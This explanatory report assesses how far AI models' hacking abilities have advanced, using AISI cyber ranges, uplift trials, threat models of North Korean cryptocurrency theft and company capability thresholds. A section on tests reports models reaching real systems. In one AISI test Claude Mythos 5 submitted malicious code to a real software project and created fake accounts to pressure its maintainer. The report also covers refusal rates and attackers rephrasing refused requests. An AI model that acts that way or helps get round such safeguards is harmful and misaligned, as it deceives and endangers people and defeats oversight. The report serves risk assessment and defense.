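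AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and then how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a fairly low limit on computing, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

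Other sets of puzzles have also become too easy for models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of browser flaws on which Mythos Preview had gained full control in about half the cases. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the older ones. Either way, 39% is the better guide to what a hacker could do with a flaw that has just become public.

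A good puzzle score doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole intrusion, which links dozens of steps across many computers. In the comparison Digital Watch reported, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert puzzles, 71.4% to 68.6%, but finished fewer of the simulated intrusions.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI runs those intrusions in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May and also finished Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

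AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and that its builders did not plant a route for models to find.

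| Reported | Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
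| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The difference between three and six successes in ten could easily be chance. Twelve out of twelve is much stronger evidence, since a model with a success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving it. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only three OpenAI models, so it is unknown how far Mythos Preview would have got in the same network.

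The models received a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, but no advice on how to reach the goal. Zorz writes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that they designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the range had not been expected to fall until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

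*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took about a third as long and cost about two-fifths as much as the median GPT-6 Astra run, although OpenAI released the two models about two months apart. These costs matter mainly for attacks on many targets. A thousand attempts at $168 each would cost $168,000, less than a small team of American programmers earns in a year.

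### How close Zero Energy came to a real network

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. An error in the network setup also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they could skip part of the attack AISI had meant to test.

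Zero Energy was also small and had no cloud services, real users or leftovers from old systems. A real company's cloud provider might notice an intrusion, but its forgotten servers and careless employees might make one easier.

AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That fairly describes what the models could do in this network, but they might do worse in others. A company with an alert security team could well stop an attack that succeeds in an unwatched simulation.

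There is some evidence that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate tasks. The newer model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Better evasion therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

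### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model reaches the level above that, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in the real world, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
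- It can devise a new way of attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish with only a general goal to work from.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when that model launched in November, and AISI said the Zero Energy results supported the rating for both models. The results are good evidence that the models can pursue a general goal through a whole attack, but weaker evidence that they can break into many real critical systems, because AISI tested them on one simulated network.

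Irregular had concluded that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had not seen it succeed against fully hardened ones. The findings may not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy's setup had the weaknesses described above. Still, Critical does not mean that every network is vulnerable.

The rating also describes what a model could do without safeguards, because AISI had switched them off. OpenAI's customers get the models with safeguards on. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate for single requests is weak evidence of how many whole attacks would get past the safeguards. An attacker can rephrase a refused request many times, but a 15-hour intrusion requires the model to keep complying with requests,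 and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

North Korean hackers could avoid the safeguards by downloading a model and running it themselves. In 2025, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in AISI's hacking tests. AISI later found a smaller gap, but warned that the smaller gap did not predict whether downloadable models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

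### What AI adds to a human hacker

A range tests a model working alone, but a state with trained hackers would probably use the model alongside them. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. To measure this uplift, researchers need human participants, preferably in a randomized trial where chance decides who gets AI.

RAND, an American research institute, ran the main trial of this kind on behalf of AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people whose hacking skills were below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks of differing difficulty. Only half could use leading AI models of 2025.

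AI made little measurable difference. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI was useless. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 20 percentage points, and novices made up only part of each group. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that half needed at least three follow-ups.

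Newer models soon made the result much less relevant. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act as agents, using models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The human participants had been given eight hours. Comparing novices with and without a chatbot is no longer useful for these tasks, because a novice can hand the whole task to an agent.

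The closest evidence on skilled people comes from a competition held in November 2025 by Hack The Box, which runs hacking challenges and training. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents with human oversight attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, which they solved at 3.89 times the human rate. Among the best 5% of teams, the advantage was much smaller, though those AI teams were considerably faster.

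| Study | Group | Success with AI | Speed with AI | Chance decided who had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices | 18 percentage points higher on the easiest attack | 2.2 times as fast | Yes |
| Aguirre and colleagues | People with technical backgrounds | 5 percentage points higher on the easiest attack | 1.4 times as fast | Yes |
| Hack The Box | Best 5% of teams | 1.69 times the solve rate | 3 to 4 times as fast | No |

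The competition's figures for elite teams should be read with caution. Five percent of 120 is only six teams, and teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in skill or effort. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box also sells training to companies and could gain business from those worried by results like these.

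Other studies involved experts but covered different questions. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) gave 24 self-described experts and 24 novices one challenge with AI and one without. This is a good design for measuring uplift, but the study tested only the analysis of unfamiliar programs, one of the many skills an intrusion requires. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants in a live competition, mainly to learn how they worked with an AI assistant and how much they trusted it.

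*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* compared ten security professionals with AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. An agent system called ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the professionals. It found nine real weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were correct, which implies about two were false. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The study shows that agents can do useful work on a real network, but it didn't measure how much an agent's help would improve the professionals' results.

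None of these studies tested hackers as experienced as TraderTraitor's, and no public trial appears to have done so. The RAND trial's results suggest that experts gain less from AI than novices do on any one task. If so, AI would help North Korea's less skilled groups more than its best one. But a trial in which each person works on a single challenge can't measure how much an expert gains by supervising AI agents that work on many targets at once. The Chinese and Russian campaigns that Anthropic described are better evidence of that benefit than any of the trials.

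### Models that reached real companies during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. Most used basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

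In a separate incident in July, during an AISI test that allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI said no harm resulted. Of all these cases, this one came closest to the deception in a North Korean theft, although creating a few fake accounts involves far less deception than months of job interviews.

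These incidents show that success in a range's artificial network carries over to real networks when the targets are weakly protected, which addresses a common objection to ranges. They are much weaker evidence about well-defended companies, because those companies try to eliminate exposed passwords. The incidents also give no success rate, because there is no public count of the real systems that models tried and failed to enter. None of the models was trying to steal money or stay hidden for weeks.

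Reports of actual attacks fit this picture. In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of security updates from software makers. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using tools built for legitimate security testing, often with cheap downloadable models or access from illegal resellers. But the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. AI was making ordinary intrusions faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is a serious problem for companies with poor defenses.

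### What a theft requires beyond a range

A large cryptocurrency theft includes an intrusion like those in the ranges, but also much that no range covers.

| Part of a theft | What happened in known cases | What the ranges include | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an employee | Fake job interviews at Binance; about six months of contact at Drift | Nothing | Phishing and persuasion experiments, with much shorter contact |
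| Moving through the network | Nine days at Binance from two engineers' computers to the theft | Most of what they measure | Puzzles for single steps |
| Avoiding detection | About six weeks inside Bitget | Automated protection in Zero Energy, but nobody responding to alerts | Irregular's evasion tasks |
| Getting a transfer approved | A hijacked signing service at Binance; a falsified web page at Bybit | Nothing | Smart-contract tests, which involve no human approval |
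| Laundering | About seven months for the Bybit money | Nothing | No public test appears to exist |

Watchful defenders could change the results most. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two simulated attacks by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA's testers got into both organizations. The water facility quickly isolated them and blocked their attempts to go further, while the government organization failed to act on its security alerts. The outcome depended on how defenders responded after the break-in, which tests on a range without defenders don't measure.

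Even a small risk of discovery adds up over a long intrusion. If an intrusion took 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and each step carried an independent 2% chance of alerting someone who would stop the attack, the intruder would get through unnoticed only 52% of the time. At 5% per step, that falls to 19%. The 2% and 5% rates are invented, and a careful hacker would avoid the noisiest steps. But AISI's April test did not penalize models for setting off alerts, so they had no reason to be careful. RAND recommends tests with active defenders, though Sperisen and colleagues point out that these cost much more to build and that their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

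Administrative control of a network also doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the money. At Bybit, the hackers had to make a false transfer look routine to the people approving it. Coins sent to an address that nobody controls are lost, and a failed transfer can warn the victim. A model in a range, by contrast, can fail and try again for only the cost of the computing.

Comparing how long tests and real thefts take is also misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours for Zero Energy, while North Korean hackers spent about six weeks inside Bitget. A model could probably do some of the hackers' work faster, but it would do much less to shorten any time they spent waiting or staying quiet.

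## From test results to threat models

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, but that doesn't show how much more money thieves will steal. To estimate that, analysts build a threat model, a structured account of who might attack, what methods they would use, how often they would attack and how much victims would lose.

### From steps to losses

The analyst chooses an actor and a target, lists the steps the attack requires, and estimates the chance of success at each step, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives p, the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. As in the income formula, multiplying p by the number of attempts (N) and the average loss (V) gives the victims' expected yearly loss.

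Suppose a theft from an exchange has four steps, with invented chances of success: 30% for deceiving an employee, 30% for reaching the signing system, 40% for staying undetected and 50% for getting the transfers through. An attempt would then succeed 1.8% of the time. At about 550 attempts a year and an average loss of $128 million per successful theft, victims would lose roughly $1.3 billion a year, close to North Korea's long-run record. If AI raised the chance of deceiving an employee to 60%, expected losses would double.

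But 20 attempts a year with a 50% chance of success would match the record equally well. Perfect tools could then only double the success rate, whereas they could raise a 1.8% rate 55-fold. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth, so the same test result fits very different forecasts.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) ask which steps of an attack AI could make much cheaper. Some steps take months of expert work, which has kept complex attacks largely to well-funded groups. They think the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of those steps. They propose tracking it the way statisticians track inflation, by re-measuring the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve.

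The researchers analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches. From these they chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown software flaws. They used breach timelines and expert interviews to identify the steps where attackers usually struggle, then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished puzzles that required the skills for those steps. The model solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale.

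Those scores are out of date, but the differences between skills are still instructive. Gemini solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding discovery and attribution, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% on evasion. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the hardest step for AI seems to have changed within about 18 months. A bottleneck analysis therefore needs frequent updating.

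Defenders can use the framework to identify which steps to watch, but not to estimate how many attacks cheaper steps would lead to or how much money would be lost. Cost is also a poor guide to North Korea's largest thefts, for which a higher chance of success matters much more than a cheaper attempt.

### SaferAI's estimates of probability and loss

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates losses in dollars. The team, led by the research organization SaferAI, modeled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They started from data on attacks made with little or no help from AI, then estimated how each number would change if attackers had a model that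 could solve puzzles of a given difficulty.

No data connect puzzle scores to real losses, so Murray and colleagues asked experts for estimates. Nine of the 43 they approached agreed to take part, and these nine covered only one scenario, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small companies. They discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates by simulating five invented experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

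According to these estimates, the AI of 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Attackers' gains did not consistently rise or fall with skill. Murray and colleagues also looked at whether AI would let attackers move on to richer and better-defended victims, a shift that could matter a great deal for North Korea. They found no clear evidence of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for attacks on infrastructure.

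Expected losses fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Claude's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop comes from the method. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which lowers the average when a few huge losses dominate. North Korea's thefts, for example, average $128 million, but $39 million without the five largest. An estimator who gave a narrow range around $39 million would cut the expected loss by 70% even if AI had changed nothing.

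In the ransomware scenario, where Murray and colleagues could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The resulting increases in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

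None of the nine scenarios describes a state stealing money. The attackers who want money are criminals of at most moderate skill, while the most capable attackers spy or sabotage infrastructure. Murray and colleagues also found no suitable test of social engineering, so they used hacking puzzles instead. Their results are therefore of little use for assessing a theft like the one from Binance, although their method could cover one.

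### A dollar estimate from 2026

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 report, keeps much of this structure. It recommends Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also used. These networks link probabilities so that a new test result updates every estimate that depends on it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied the approach to newer models. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of the increase would come from low-skilled attackers, but they acknowledge that this share reflects how they divided the $500 billion. Most of their other inputs are also their own judgments.

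They assumed that AI would increase the number of attacks by the two most skilled of their five classes of attacker, but not the chance that each attack succeeds. They kept the damage per attack fixed for all five classes. These assumptions exclude the gains that would matter most to a group that makes a few carefully prepared attempts at very large sums.

### Whose ability grows most

AI gives the largest relative gain to criminals who previously could not carry out an intrusion. In RAND's experiment, an AI agent completed each attack with instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. But the companies that novices can break into usually hold less money, and few novices know anyone who could launder a large theft. Cryptocurrency hacks by people outside North Korea averaged about $3.5 million in 2024.

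Other sanctioned states might gain a new source of income, though there is less evidence for this possibility than for the other two. Iran and Russia have skilled hackers and good reasons to want money outside the banking system, and AI could spare them some of the years that North Korea spent learning to rob exchanges. It is less clear that a lack of skill has held them back. Both earn money from oil exports, and both may expect to lose more diplomatically than North Korea does by robbing foreign companies. If these are the reasons they have held back, easier hacking would change little.

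The argument that AI could increase North Korean theft depends on gains in absolute terms. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 paper, argues that for biological weapons, states may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement can matter more when they combine it with specialists and equipment. North Korea's hackers already have launderers, shell companies and intermediaries, so a modest improvement could matter more for them too.

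TRM Labs' figures for 2026 imply that North Korea took $7.4 billion and everyone else about $1.3 billion. A 10% rise in North Korea's takings would add as much money as a 57% rise in everyone else's. In 2024, a year without a record theft, Chainalysis's figures imply that a 16% rise in everyone else's takings would have matched a 10% rise in North Korea's. So in cryptocurrency theft, North Korea probably gains the most money from AI, although novices probably gain the most ability. Across all cybercrime, other criminals may well gain more money than North Korea, because phishing and fraud have so many more victims.

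Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reported that North Korea's groups were expanding their use of AI, but to varying degrees. A single estimate for the whole country could therefore hide a large gain by one of its weaker groups.

### Thresholds for novices and for states

AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' thresholds for hacking. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, and Google DeepMind by whether a model gives enough help with major attacks to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic dropped hacking from the list of categories in its policy in February 2026 and had no hacking threshold in July, when Anterola and colleagues wrote. It still restricted access to Mythos Preview, so a company can act without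 a threshold, but outsiders then have no published rule to check its actions against.

Choosing a test can also mean assuming a particular kind of attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, makes this point about automated tests, experts' attempts to misuse a model, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Suppose AI raised a skilled group's success rate from 40% to 44%. If the group's thefts already caused $1.28 billion in losses a year, the higher success rate would add $128 million a year. A trial with novices would miss this effect, and a conventional trial with experts would need about 2,400 people in each group to detect it reliably.

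Conversely, a threshold built around states can miss harm from novices. If a model enabled 10,000 novices to steal $50,000 each per year, it would add $500 million in annual losses without making any expert more capable. A company that wants to cover both states and novices needs separate thresholds, or one based on total expected harm, which is much harder to measure.

Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies, at a minimum, strengthen safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, within a fixed computing budget. To keep one lucky run from triggering this requirement, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end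 of at least 5% would fix this, because a model would then need three successes in ten attempts. They preferred zero because any other number is harder to defend.

### Who can use the strongest models

The harm a model causes also depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate by a factor for access, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through its developer's service. To bring the $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, restrictions would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of that level. They conclude that keeping the model inside the company is the only option that would clearly achieve this. Limiting it to vetted customers might be enough, but only if independent audits showed that the checks worked.

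On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned a broad release but would give only a small group of testers the model's full hacking ability. In November, OpenAI introduced a model specialized in finding and fixing flaws, along with a program to expand access for trusted defenders (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

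There is some evidence that restricting the strongest models works, at least for a time. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic described for December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can report only what it detects.

The record for ordinary accounts is worse. Companies have banned North Korean users, but usually after they had used the models. The monitoring team reports that TraderTraitor obtained accounts with two AI providers. Identity checks may be less effective against North Korea than against most criminals, because its remote workers have passed employers' checks under false names for years. A check that stopped 98.5% of criminals could cut the harm they cause by about as much, but a state group might need only one working account, so an average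 for all attackers probably understates its access.

Anyone can download open-weight models, which trail the best models by some months and aren't subject to account restrictions. Restricting the best models therefore mostly delays attackers' access to similar capabilities. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can shorten that delay, and the resulting model may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a coordinated distillation campaign that the company disrupted in September 2026. It is not publicly known how much hacking ability distillation transfers.

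### How fast defenders adopt AI

Murray and colleagues left AI-assisted defense out of their estimates because they thought attackers probably adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues also assumed no AI-assisted defense, but tested how much that assumption mattered. If defenders' AI canceled 75% of the added harm from low-skilled attackers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. The higher figure may not be the upper bound they say it is, because defenders' own AI tools can also give attackers new ways in, as at Binance.

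Delays matter as much as adoption. If defenders get a new ability to find flaws A months before attackers do, and need D months to install the repairs, attackers can use those flaws for D minus A months. With a head start of eight months, a company that needs a year is exposed for four months, while one that needs six months is never exposed. Installing repairs a month sooner helps the slower company as much as keeping the model from attackers for another month, and it doesn't depend on anyone's access controls. But faster repairs don't stop attackers from deceiving employees.

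### How much one theft should change the estimate

Before the Binance theft, North Korea had carried out only one theft of more than $1 billion in almost ten years. The second doubles the simple estimate of the rate, from about 0.1 to 0.2 per year. The average yearly loss also roughly doubled, from about $660 million to $1.3 billion. With only two such thefts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40 years to three in four years, by standard statistics.

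The theft is weaker evidence about AI. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that AI has doubled the rate of billion-dollar thefts, from 0.15 to 0.3 per year, and a 50% chance that it has had no effect. The chance of at least one such theft in a given year is 26% if AI has doubled the rate and 14% if it hasn't. A year with one should raise this person's confidence that AI doubled the rate from 50% to about 65%, and a year without one should lower it to 46%. Even 65% is too high, because larger hot wallets or more practice by the thieves could also have raised the rate.

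The Binance theft should most change estimates of how much a single theft can cost. Anyone who had treated Bybit's loss of about $1.5 billion as the worst case would have underestimated it by a factor of four. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme losses poorly because they asked for average damage and a range around it. They suggest modeling rare, very large losses separately, which seems essential for cryptocurrency theft.

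### Measurements that would improve the estimates

Cyber ranges with active defenders would probably improve threat models most, because the chance of staying undetected is among the least certain estimates in any model of a long intrusion. Testers could record the step at which defenders noticed the attack and how long they took to stop it, then repeat the test with defenders who also had AI.

Studies with experts would show how much AI helps people who are already skilled at hacking. Nobody can run a realistic trial with a foreign state's best hackers, as Murray and colleagues point out, so professional security testers are the closest substitute. There are too few testers for a trial with thousands of people, but researchers could instead give each one many tasks and compare that person's results with and without AI.

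Researchers should also report costs for each step. AISI's median of $168 for a whole run on its hardest range doesn't show how the spending was divided among steps. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring each step's time, success rate and required expertise, and how easily an attacker can repeat it against other targets. With the same measurements for people working without AI, analysts could see whether AI had removed a bottleneck or only sped up a step that was already easy.

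Data on the number of attempts and the use of AI in real attacks can come only from incident reports. Binance's count of 57 stopped threats would be much more useful if the company had said how far each one got. A good report would state what evidence there was of AI, at which step the attackers used it, and whether they had managed that step without it before. Anterola and colleagues hope that the reporting required by European and Californian AI laws will supply some of this information. But those laws mainly cover AI developers, so they may not require an exchange to report an attack it stops.
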